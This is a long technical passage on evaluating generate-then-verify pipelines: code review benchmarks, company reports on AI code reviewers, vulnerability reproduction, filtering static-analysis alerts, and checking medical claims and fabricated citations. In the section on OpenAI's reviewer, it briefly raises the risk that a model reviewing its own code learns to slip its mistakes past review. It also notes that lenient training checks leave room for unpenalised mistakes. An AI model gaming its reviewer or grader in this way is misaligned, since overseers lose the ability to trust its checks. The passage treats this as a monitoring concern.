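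| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 32.1% | 15.5% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code's own review command | 15.9% | 12.7% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCodeReview | 37.8% | 11.7% | 17.9% |

None of these systems had both high precision and high recall. The list may favor OpenCodeReview somewhat, because several people worked on both AACR-Bench and OpenCodeReview, and one of the two systems that filled the pool was an internal review tool.

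In the second and fourth rows, Claude Code ran a generate-then-verify pipeline. It had instructions to report only issues it was certain of and to start a separate agent to validate each one. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this pipeline produced about 380 comments, compared with about 7,400 when the model reviewed one block at a time. It produced about 13 fewer unmatched comments for each matched one it lost, which would be worthwhile at the earlier rate of 7.3 false alarms per real finding. But the two setups also differ in their prompts and in how much code the model could see, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the validation step.

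### Deciding whether a finding matches a known fault

Measured recall depends on the rule for deciding when a finding matches a listed fault. The simplest rules compare wording, and they can fail badly. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues describe a case in which a human reviewer and Codex both warned that a function read a list element before checking the list's structure. Two measures of shared wording scored the similarity of the two warnings at 0 and 7 out of 100, and a comparison of meaning based on embeddings scored it at 55.

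Matching by location alone accepts too many matches. If AACR-Bench required only that the line numbers overlap, Claude Sonnet 4.5's recall in the first row of the table would rise from 42.9% to 73.3%. A location rule can also reject a correct match, for instance when a finding gives the line that calls a faulty function and the list gives the function itself.

A model can compare the meaning of two comments, but its answer depends on what it has to decide. Pereira and colleagues had three models judge the same comments by GPT-5-mini:

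| Judge | Known bugs found | Comments judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26% | 96% |

The judges roughly agreed on how many known bugs the comments had found, because they could compare each comment with a description of the bug. When judging usefulness, they had no code to check the comments against and were told to label a comment as noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. The share judged useful is therefore a poor estimate of precision. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) also found that models agreed with people more closely when deciding whether a comment identified a specific defect (weighted kappa of 0.67 to 0.73) than when scoring its general quality (0.55 to 0.60).

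A judge that matches findings to faults is itself a kind of verifier, with its own t and f. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments match a known fault, and the judge recognizes 80% of these but also accepts 5% of the other 900. It will count 125 matches, so the measured share is 12.5% instead of 10%. If the team has estimated the judge's rates on a sample that people have matched by hand, it can correct the result:

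true share = (measured share − f) / (t − f)

In the example, this gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 10%.

The team should also match findings and faults one to one, as Kumar does. Otherwise three comments about the same bug could count as three correct findings, and one vague comment could count as finding several bugs.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues turn each human comment into a test instead of comparing comments. They have a coding agent revise the code according to the tool's review, then run the test. This checks whether the review led to the right fix, which is stricter than checking whether it found the fault. In one example, a human reviewer and Claude Code both flagged a 200-character limit. The human wanted an unlimited text field, while Claude Code suggested a higher limit or a note explaining it, so the revised code failed the test. Counting this as a miss makes sense for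 judging the advice, but it understates how many faults the tool found.

### Signals from users

Labeling takes time, so companies often report what users do with the findings instead. These figures are useful for spotting changes in a product over time, but they are poor estimates of precision.

#### Findings marked wrong

Suppose a code reviewer delivers 1,000 findings, of which 600 are correct and 400 are wrong. If users mark only 2% of the wrong ones, they mark 8 findings. The company can then report that users marked under 1% of findings as wrong, although precision is 60%. If users never mark a correct finding by mistake,

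share marked wrong = (1 − precision) × share of wrong findings that users mark

The same figure of 0.8% is therefore compatible with very different levels of precision:

| Share of wrong findings that users mark | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 4% | 80% |
| 2% | 60% |

To find out which row applies, the company can pick 100 delivered findings at random and have someone judge every one.

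#### Positive reactions

Reactions have the same problem. Suppose half of 1,000 comments are correct, and users give a thumbs up to 8% of the correct ones and a thumbs down to 2% of the wrong ones. That makes 40 positive reactions and 10 negative ones, so 80% of reactions are positive while precision is 50%. OpenAI's figure of over 80% positive reactions is therefore weak evidence about precision.

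#### Comments followed by a change

The share of comments that lead to a code change, 52.7% within OpenAI, can understate or overstate precision. A programmer may agree with a finding but leave it for later, or make a harmless change just to close the comment. If a coding agent wrote the code and was told to resolve every comment, the share mostly reflects that instruction.

#### Counting silence as perfect precision

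OpenHands, which makes coding agents, measures its code reviewer by using a model to list the suggestions made on each pull request and identify which appear in the final code (Wang and Smith, 2026, *The Verification Stack*). Precision is the share of the reviewer's suggestions that developers adopted, and a pull request on which it made no suggestions counts as 100% precision.

Counting a pull request with no suggestions as 100% precise can raise the average score a great deal, and a reviewer that never commented would score 100%. Suppose a reviewer makes two suggestions on each of 40 pull requests and none on another 60, and developers adopt half of the suggestions. Precision over all 80 suggestions is 50%, but the average over pull requests is (40 × 50% + 60 × 100%) / 100, or 80%.

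Staying silent on a clean change is valuable, but it should be measured separately, for example as the share of clean changes on which the reviewer raises no false alarm. AACR-Bench adds up the counts from all pull requests before calculating precision and recall, according to *AACR-Bench Harbor*, a repackaged version of the benchmark. A silent review then has no effect on precision, but it lowers recall if the change contained a listed issue.

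Wang and Smith define recall as the share of all adopted suggestions that came from the automated reviewer. This leaves out bugs that nobody mentioned. It also favors whoever comments first, because a second reviewer has little reason to repeat a point. In 85% of cases, the automated reviewer commented before people reviewed the code.

### A fair comparison

A team should test whether a verifier is worthwhile by comparing the whole pipeline with the generator alone and with a single pass by the same model under a strict prompt. The strict single pass matters because much of the verifier's apparent benefit may come simply from reporting fewer findings, which a sentence in the prompt could achieve with less compute.

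A comparison should also give each system the same budget. Pereira and colleagues found that all four models they tested caught a larger share of known bugs after revising their own reviews, with GPT-5-mini rising from 23% to 34%. But they did not report costs, so a second independent review might have done as well for the same money.

Suppose four systems review a codebase with 50 known faults, and the team has labeled all their findings:

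| System | Cost | Real faults | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | $1 | 40 | 60 | 40% | 80% |
| Strict single pass | $1 | 22 | 4 | 85% | 44% |
| Strict single pass with more reasoning | $2 | 28 | 5 | 85% | 56% |
| Pipeline | $2 | 30 | 5 | 86% | 60% |

The check seems to have more than doubled the generator's precision. But a strict single pass at the same cost is nearly as precise and finds only two fewer faults, so the pipeline's advantage over it is small.

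Two systems rarely have the same precision, so one result for each is often not enough to compare them. In the AACR-Bench table, OpenCodeReview beat Codex on both precision and recall with GPT-5.5, and it used fewer tokens. With Claude Opus 4.8, however, it had much higher precision than Claude Code but slightly lower recall, so the better choice depends on how much a missed fault matters.

A team can compare the systems by running each at several levels of strictness and plotting precision against recall. It can vary the prompt for the single pass, as OpenAI did when comparing its reviewers, and the verifier's threshold for the pipeline. For the generator alone, it can keep only the candidates the generator gave the highest confidence. The team can then compare the curves at the precision it needs. If they cross, the pipeline may be better for a short, reliable list and worse for a long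 one.

All systems should review the same changes, and the same judge should score all their findings. Findings on one change are not independent, so margins of error should come from resampling whole changes. Pereira and colleagues did this with their 174 changes and got a 95% interval of 26% to 39% for a measured recall of 32%. A difference of two faults out of 50, as in the example, could easily be due to chance. If two systems disagree on a fifth of the faults, a team needs about 600 known faults to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points in recall.

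## Use in code review and vulnerability reports

Several companies have published results from running generate-then-verify pipelines on their own code. Most of the figures are for a whole system in daily use, so working out how much the verifier contributes takes some work.

### Anthropic's code reviewer

Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the code on the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Osmani. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that agents search each pull request for bugs in parallel, verifiers vote on each finding, and the system ranks the surviving findings by severity. An open finding blocks the merge. In the version Anthropic sells, findings don't block a merge by default, and customers can set their own standard of evidence. For example, Anthropic's documentation suggests requiring a citation to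 a line of source code for every claim about behavior.

Ranking by severity does not reliably put the correct findings first. In Song's experiment with planted errors, Claude labeled 55% of its correct findings and 28% of its false ones as major or critical. The GPT and Gemini models gave those labels to 70% of their correct findings and 55% of their false ones. Reading only the findings labeled major or critical would therefore have multiplied the odds that a finding was correct by about 1.9 for Claude and 1.3 for the others.

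When the product launched in March 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. A review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average. Reviews produced findings for 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and 31% of changes of under 50 lines. The larger changes averaged 7.5 findings each, compared with 0.5 for the smaller ones.

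These figures don't isolate the verifier's effect. A verifier can only remove comments, so the rise from 16% to 54% must come from the agents that search for bugs, and the share would have been at least as high without the verifier. The figure of less than 1% depends on how many wrong findings engineers bother to mark.

In October 2026, Osmani, Lunt and Wang reported that the number of merged pull requests had more than doubled from June to September, while the share that the team had to revert (undo) fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by 40%, there would have been 20% more reverts.

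The October figures also reflect many checks besides the verifier. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context. The pull request then goes through automated tests, the bug review, a separate security review, human approval for riskier changes, and another round of tests just before the merge. The team also releases changes gradually and can switch off a faulty feature without reverting its code, in which case the figure would not include that failure. To isolate the verifier's effect, the team could label a sample of the findings that the verifiers voted down.

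The software developer paddo (2026) recounts in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that the team turns every past incident into a test case for its reviewer and drops any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that doesn't raise its score. Running these tests with and without the votes would show how many real bugs the votes discard, but not how many false alarms they remove.

Repeated reviews have also caused problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

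### A cheaper design at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that uses models from several companies. Up to seven specialized agents look for problems in areas such as security and performance. A coordinator then merges duplicate findings and drops those that look speculative or false, reading the source code to check uncertain ones. The coordinator normally runs on a stronger model than the specialized agents.

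In its first month, the system completed 131,246 reviews, averaging 1.2 findings and $1.19 each. The median review took under four minutes. Each change went through 2.7 reviews on average, so reviewing a change cost about $3.25. About 52% of spending went to the strongest models, which only the coordinator used, to check, merge and write up findings.

The price is far below Anthropic's, but the figures don't show which system is the better value, because they give the number of findings but not how many were correct or how many bugs the system missed. Cloudflare also says the number of findings is low largely because the prompts list what not to report, so the coordinator's filtering is only part of the explanation.

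### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in its reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms, because it believed a finding should be worth more to the programmer than the time it takes to check. Trębacz and colleagues report that pull request authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's agent. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

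The lower rate for Codex's code could mean that the reviewer raised more false alarms there, or that people treat comments on an agent's work differently. Because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, it might also learn to get its own mistakes past the review. Trębacz and colleagues use the comparison to watch for this more serious problem, and they conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code. However, a bug that the reviewer misses produces no comment, so it doesn't affect the share of comments that lead to a change. The reviewer could miss many of Codex's mistakes while that share stayed at 46%.

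#### How much computation a check needs

Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer with less computation. They took problems that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's code and people had confirmed, then measured how many the newer reviewer found under different limits on its reasoning. Even when it used a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it caught a large share of the serious problems. They report that further computation mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

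Recall was lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people, and it fell faster on Codex's code as the reviewer's budget shrank. A team that limits this budget to save money should therefore test the limit separately on agent-written code.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a test built from known problems can't show whether new findings are correct. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a check using little compute can find many known serious bugs, but it can't show how many additional bugs a check using more compute would find.

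#### Checks used in training

OpenAI prioritizes recall over avoiding false alarms in the automated checks that grade code during training. The same check can be good for training and bad for programmers. Suppose a sensitive check flags 95% of faulty programs and 30% of correct ones, while a tolerant check flags 60% of faulty programs and 5% of correct ones.

Suppose a program earns a training reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 otherwise. Under the sensitive check, correct programs earn 0.70 on average and faulty ones 0.05, a difference of 0.65. Under the tolerant check, the averages are 0.95 and 0.40, a difference of 0.55. The sensitive check therefore gives a stronger training signal in favor of correct code. It also leaves fewer kinds of mistakes that the model could learn to make without penalty.

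Suppose that programmers submit 100 changes, of which 10 are faulty. The sensitive check flags about 9.5 faulty changes and 27 correct ones, so 26% of its warnings are right. The tolerant check flags 6 faulty changes and 4.5 correct ones, so 57% of its warnings are right. Many programmers would stop reading the sensitive check's warnings.

Trębacz and colleagues give another reason to distinguish checks used in training from code review. A check in training can use extra information about the task, while a reviewer often has to infer what the programmer intended. A sensitive check is also risky in training, because a model that learns to satisfy it may write overly cautious code.

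### Do votes by one model share blind spots?

The reviewers Anthropic describes are all Claude models, and paddo objects that their votes are not independent: "If Claude has a blind spot, five Claudes share it." In paddo's tests, models repeated their mistakes. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

paddo also keeps a log of code reviews, a small record by one developer. Between September 20 and October 27, 2026, it included 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that held up when Claude checked it, and in 29 it found a serious one. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

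The log probably overstates the benefit of a second model. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 cases. Some of the bugs may not have existed at the first review, because paddo sometimes changed the code before the second. Claude's reviews ran at medium effort, and a small model extracted the counts from the reports. Most importantly, the log has no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs.

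The log is also mainly evidence about searching for bugs, while the objection is about voting on them. In paddo's workflow, a second model proposes bugs and Claude decides which are real. If Claude wrongly rejected some of them, the second models were right more often than the log shows. Adding a second model to the search can raise recall, but it doesn't correct Claude's voting mistakes.

In Song's experiment, described earlier, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found more planted errors than two reviews by Claude, but not clearly more than two by GPT-5.4. Claude's reviews also differed from one another. Two of them shared 52% of their findings on average, compared with 46% for a review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4.

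A second model can also make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 medium and hard contest problems. A reviewer that could not run the code then read each draft and submitted either the original or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Cost per problem |
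|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude | None | 106 | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

Claude's review helped GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5's review broke 13 of Claude's working programs and fixed only three faulty ones. A single pass by Claude, the stronger model, was the better choice on these tasks because it solved slightly more problems than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost. The reviewers rewrote programs instead of accepting or rejecting findings, so a pipeline that checked each proposed correction, as paddo's does, might have broken fewer working programs.

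Sometimes no available model is good enough to be a useful verifier. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones. The four Claude models and three Chinese models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the three OpenAI models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Every model's acceptance rate for correct implementations exceeded its rate for wrong ones by at most 15 percentage points. A reviewer that accepted 92% of correct implementations and 77% of wrong ones, for example, would raise precision from 50% to only 54%.

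The difference in strictness may also explain the results in paddo's log. OpenAI's Codex was one of the second reviewers, and a stricter reviewer will report bugs that a lenient one let through, even if it is no better at telling correct code from faulty code.

The objection is partly right because one model's votes share errors, but a second model is worth adding only if it reviews that kind of code well. A team can test this by comparing the second model with a second run of the first, using the team's own past bugs and the same budget.

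### Reproducing a suspected vulnerability

A verifier for security vulnerabilities can often test a suspected flaw, not just vote on whether it is real. OpenAI's Codex Security, an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities, tries to reproduce a suspected flaw before reporting it, according to OpenAI's help page. It does this in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run the program without endangering a real system.

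Reproduction is a strong check because a persuasive but mistaken argument can't make a sound program fail. One run that triggers the fault proves it exists, so f is close to zero. A few wrong reports can still pass, for instance if the agent changed the program's settings in a way no real user would.

Failing to reproduce a reported bug is much weaker evidence than reproducing it. Li and colleagues point out in their study of kernel warnings that one run triggering a bug is enough to confirm it, but dismissing a warning requires ruling out every such run. A pipeline that discards every report it can't reproduce will therefore miss some real flaws.

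| Real flaw | Why the attempt may fail | What else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic bug | The program breaks a rule without crashing | A test of the rule itself |
| Timing bug | The fault appears only when two operations overlap | Many runs, or a tool that detects conflicting operations |
| Flaw that depends on the surroundings | The sandbox lacks a service, device or setting | A sandbox that copies the real system |
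| Flaw that needs a complex input | The program rejects the agent's input too early | A tool that builds valid inputs |

Logic bugs are probably the most important of these. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules a program should follow, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. One of the bugs in paddo's log counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out. Such a bug doesn't cause a crash, so a sandbox run reveals it only if the verifier knows that each refund should count once.

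#### Microsoft's system

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a system that uses more than 100 specialized agents and several models. Some agents search the code, and others argue for and against each finding. The system then merges duplicate findings, which keeps it from reproducing the same flaw twice. For types of bug that allow it, the system then builds and runs an input that triggers the flaw.

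On a private test driver with 21 planted vulnerabilities, MDASH found all 21 and raised no false alarms. Microsoft also tested it on old versions of two Windows components, using vulnerabilities that the company had since confirmed. MDASH found 96% of the 28 in one component and all seven in the other.

These are Microsoft's own results, and the samples are small. By the Wilson formula, 27 out of 28 is compatible with a true recall of 82% to 99%, and seven out of seven with anything above 65%. Microsoft warns that these results don't predict the same recall on future bugs. The zero false alarms come from one run on the test driver, and the results for the Windows components cover only recall. A new type of flaw that nobody had found in five years would not be on either list.

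Much of the 96% depended on a tool that Microsoft wrote for that component. The tool builds valid log files to trigger a suspected flaw. Microsoft says that a finding without such proof is in practice "an entry on a triage backlog".

Another Microsoft result gives a rough idea of how often reproduction fails. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The agent receives the vulnerable code and a general description of the flaw, and must trigger it. MDASH succeeded in 88% of cases, so discarding every flaw it failed to reproduce would have lost about 12% of these real vulnerabilities. Some of the failed attempts were sound but used an input format that the benchmark's test program didn't accept. The loss could be larger for logic bugs, which this kind of benchmark is poorly suited to test.

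Labeling unreproduced findings is therefore better than discarding them. Suppose that 40 of 100 suspected flaws are real, and the sandbox reproduces 24 of the real ones and none of the others. Of the remaining 76 findings, 16 (21%) are real. That is above the 12% threshold from the earlier cost example, so they are still worth reading after the 24 reproduced ones.

#### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, the launch announcement, reports that false positive rates fell by more than half across all repositories during the test period. In one case, repeated scans of the same code produced 84% less noise. Sandbox testing doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the agent tests findings this way only "where possible" and OpenAI changed other parts of the system during the same period.

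OpenAI's announcement gives no recall figure. The agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits (recorded code changes) in 30 days and reported 792 critical findings. OpenAI presents this small number as a sign of low noise, but an agent that missed most critical flaws would also report few of them.

### Filtering alerts from static analysis

Conventional static analyzers produce long lists of alerts, most of them wrong. A language model can verify these alerts, with the analyzer serving as the generator. Du and colleagues tested six methods, each with four models, on 433 alerts from Tencent, of which 105 were real bugs. The table compares the simplest method, a basic prompt, with LLM4PFA, described earlier, which combines a model with static analysis.

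| Model | Real bugs kept, basic prompt | False alarms removed, basic prompt | Real bugs kept, LLM4PFA | False alarms removed, LLM4PFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 45% | 75% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 26% | 88% | 94% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 62% | 52% | 79% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 29% | 86% | 95% |

LLM4PFA kept more real bugs and removed far more false alarms with every model, but changing the prompt often reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Showing Claude examples of real and false alerts raised the share of false alarms it removed from 26% to 72%, but lowered the share of real bugs it kept from 83% to 74%. All four models are old, so newer ones may do better with a basic prompt.

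These recall figures count only bugs that the analyzer had reported. Most methods had the highest recall on division by zero and the lowest on null pointers, which accounted for about half of the analyzer's recorded warnings. Du and colleagues trace many of the remaining errors to long stretches of code and chains of conditions that depend on one another.

Even LLM4PFA loses 12% to 25% of the real bugs, because a model still makes the final decision. EVIDENT, the system by Li and colleagues discussed earlier, leaves that decision to a conventional analyzer. The model only writes the small program that the analyzer examines. It is not allowed to choose a narrow range for the inputs that matter, because a plausible guess about normal use could hide the bug. EVIDENT also checks the program against the path in the original warning and sends it back for repair if something is missing. If the analysis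 fails or is inconclusive, EVIDENT keeps the warning.

EVIDENT removed 49% to 64% of the 160 false alarms about Android drivers, depending on which of four models it used, and kept all 40 confirmed bugs with all four. Filters that let the model decide lost some real bugs with every model. EVIDENT's guarantee is incomplete because the analyzer examines the small program rather than the driver itself, and the checks can't catch every difference between the two.

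EVIDENT also kept a warning about a real vulnerability that an earlier model-based filter and a human reviewer had both dismissed. Tencent guards against such mistakes by having a second person examine every alert that the first reviewer calls false. A team that can't do this could discard alerts based on the analyzer alone and use the model's verdict only to rank the rest. A mistake by the model would then delay the review of a real bug but not remove the bug from the list.

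## Use in checking facts and citations

A written answer may contain a dozen factual claims in a few sentences, so a pipeline has to separate the claims before it can check them. The usual process has five steps, and each affects precision and recall.

| Step | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Write an answer | Sets the base rate | Omitted facts are usually lost for good |
| Split it into single claims | Falls if a false claim loses the detail that made it false | Rises, because one false claim no longer sinks a whole paragraph |
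| Find evidence for each claim | Rises if the search finds passages that contradict false claims | Falls if the search misses passages that support true ones |
| Judge each claim supported, refuted or unverifiable | Rises if t is greater than f | Falls if t is below 1 |
| Delete, correct or withhold | Rises with each false claim removed, but a correction can add a new error | Falls with each true claim removed |

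Withholding a whole answer because the verifier rejects one claim can greatly reduce recall. If a verifier accepts 95% of true claims and its errors are independent, an answer with eight true claims passes in full only 66% of the time. Deleting only the rejected claims would lose 5% of the true ones. Correcting a claim can save information that deletion would lose, but each rewrite is a new candidate that may also be wrong.

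### Answers about cardiology guidelines

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested this process on 160 questions about four European guidelines. GPT-5.4 wrote an answer of six or seven sentences from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper model, split the answer into claims and compared each general medical claim with five passages from the guidelines. If GPT-4.1-mini refuted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer and GPT-4.1-mini checked it again, for up to three rounds. Three runs with each of four search setups produced 1,920 final answers.

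The verifier refuted 606 claims in the first round. The researchers examined every one by hand, and a physician confirmed the real errors.

| What the refuted claim turned out to be | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong according to the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| Consistent with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source, and not contradicted by the guideline | 50 | 8% |
| Based on a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

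So 45% of the refutations were right. The best search setup raised this to 51% by storing each recommendation separately and searching only the relevant section of the guideline. However, the researchers knew which section was relevant because they had written each question from it, and a real user may not know.

The verifier also missed many errors. The 284 wrong claims included repeats and covered 59 distinct errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of these, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. These figures overstate recall, because the 59 include only errors that at least one run caught.

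To estimate what every run had missed, the physician judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. Five were wrong. The researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the sample and estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 452 of 14,274. By that estimate, the verifier caught 284 of about 736 wrong claims, or 39%, so f is roughly 0.61. Its t is about 0.98, because it refuted very few correct claims. Leaving aside the claims the verifier called unverifiable, deleting every refuted claim would have raised the share of correct claims only from about 95% to 97%.

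#### Errors from correction

Rewriting fixed 38 of the 59 distinct errors but also introduced new ones. The verifier had wrongly refuted 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guideline, and GPT-5.4, which had instructions to fix each refuted claim, turned 15 of them into errors.

The final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier refuted. Of these, 49 were wrong, and correction had introduced 17 of the 49 (35%). The other 27 refutations were mistaken.

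Masimov and colleagues report that only 32 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error and describe this as roughly a tenfold reduction from the original 284. But the 284 are wrong claims, not answers. The 32 answers contained 49 wrong claims, so the reduction is closer to sixfold. These counts also leave out wrong claims that the verifier accepted. If the estimate of 452 such claims is right, the total number of wrong claims fell by only about a third.

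#### Improving the check

When GPT-5.4 rechecked the refuted claims against the same passages, it agreed with 82% of the correct refutations but also with 48% of the refutations of claims that matched the guideline. Acting only when both models refuted a claim would have raised the share of correct refutations from 47% to 61%, but would have missed 50 of the 284 errors. GPT-5.4 had written the answers, so it may have made some of the same mistakes when checking them.

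Disagreement between the two models was more useful for deciding which claims a person should check. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of 300 claims that the cheaper model had accepted, and three of those 11 were wrong. Of 89 claims that both models accepted, two were wrong.

Most of the errors were small. Two-thirds involved a wrong number or a change in the strength of a recommendation, such as "is recommended" instead of "should be considered". One accepted claim gave a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The researchers estimate that a program that compared numbers and recommendation verbs with those in the source would have caught four of the five errors the physician found.

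The whole checking process cost less than two cents per answer, so running it three times is affordable. But pooling the runs also combines their false alarms, and each one can lead to a harmful rewrite. A team that pools runs should probably send the refuted claims to a person or the numerical check before rewriting them.

### Fabricated references

Researchers who study reference checking usually count a fabricated reference as the item to detect, which reverses the terms used so far. The detection rate is the share of fabricated references that the checker flags (1 − f), and the false positive rate is the share of real references that it flags (1 − t). Precision is the share of flagged references that are fabricated, not the share of unflagged references that are real. If 2% of references were fabricated, that second share would be 98% even without a check.

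Kim and colleagues built their benchmark, HALLMARK, from 2,526 references with 14 kinds of error, ranging from invented papers to real ones with the wrong authors. The table gives results for some of the checkers on HALLMARK's main set of 1,119 references. The last two columns come from applying the base-rate formula to the measured rates.

| Checker | Fabricated references flagged | Real references flagged | Flags that are right if 2% are fabricated | Flags that are right if 50% are fabricated |
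|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% | 56% |
| Two-stage cascade | 99% | 4% | 35% | 96% |

When 2% of references are fabricated, Gemini's flags are the most precise of any independent checker's, but it misses more than half of the fabrications. In a list of 1,000 references with 20 fabrications, it would flag about 10 fabrications and 49 real references. DeepSeek would flag 18 fabrications but also 688 real references, so a person would have to look up most of the list. Newer models may do better, but the low rate of fabrication would still limit their precision.

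Access to databases raised GPT-5.1's detection rate but did not make its flags more precise. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although each database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues isolated this effect with a simple program that searched three databases for each title. Flagging a reference when any database lacked it caught 84% of fabrications but also flagged 73% of real references. Flagging a reference only when all three lacked it reduced false alarms to 5% of real references but caught only 25% of fabrications, because many fabrications have a real title but wrong details. A checker therefore also needs to compare the authors, venue and other details with the record it finds.

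#### The two-stage cascade

The cascade begins with bibtex-updater, a rule-based program that makes these comparisons and marks each reference as verified, hallucinated or uncertain. It settled 882 of the 1,119 references. The other 237 went to a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version shown in the table), which could make up to five searches per reference and settled about half of them.

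Some references remain unresolved after both stages. Kim and colleagues advise leaving them unflagged to keep false alarms low, or flagging them to catch more of the subtle fabrications. The figures in the table count them as flagged.

The cascade's results probably overstate its performance, because the researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. They call the results an upper bound. On a second test set, the share of real references flagged rose from 3.7% to 5.8%. If 2% of references are fake, that increase alone would lower precision from 35% to about 26%.

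#### Low and high rates of fabrication

Few of the references in conference submissions are fabricated, so Kim and colleagues advise judging a checker mainly by how many real references it wrongly flags. They also recommend that a person check each flagged reference, because a flag amounts to an accusation against a named author.

Language models are more useful where fabrications are common, as in a queue of suspicious references or an author's check of a draft. If half the references were fabricated, Claude Opus 4.7 would catch nearly twice as many fabrications as Gemini, and 85% of its flags would be right. An author would probably prefer Claude in that case, while a conference with little time for review might prefer Gemini.

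The choice also depends on whether an inaccurate citation of a real paper, such as one with the wrong venue, counts as a fabrication. Some people would call it a mistake. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on such citations as false alarms, bibtex-updater alone ranked above the cascade.

### Questions with many correct answers

Some questions have dozens of correct answers. In QAMPARI, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, "Who played midfielder for Argentina?" has 98. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA*, have a model read 200 passages one at a time and list every answer that each passage might support. They then filter the list.

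The filter splits the original question into yes-or-no questions. If the task is to find people who worked at both the Curtis Institute of Music and the Juilliard School, for example, each school gets its own question. The filter also checks that the answer is a person. It retrieves one more passage for each factual question and keeps only answers that pass every check.

The researchers tested the method on QAMPARI and on RoMQA, whose questions combine several conditions. Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters generated the answers, and the smaller model did all the filtering.

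| Dataset and generator | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAMPARI, 8B | 10% | 31% | 70% | 60% | 16% | 36% |
| QAMPARI, 70B | 28% | 37% | 66% | 59% | 35% | 41% |
| RoMQA, 8B | 7% | 15% | 44% | 32% | 8% | 16% |
| RoMQA, 70B | 13% | 20% | 40% | 32% | 14% | 19% |

These are averages over questions, so F1 can't be calculated from the other columns. The precision figures are too low. Chen and colleagues examined 100 answers marked wrong from each dataset and found that 62% on QAMPARI and 48% on RoMQA were not wrong. Many were missing from the official list or were broader or narrower than the listed answer.

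The filter helped the small generator more. Treating the averages as totals gives rough estimates of the filter's error rates on QAMPARI, with t close to 0.9 for both generators and f about 0.2 for the small one and 0.6 for the large one. This fits the earlier finding that a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to detect.

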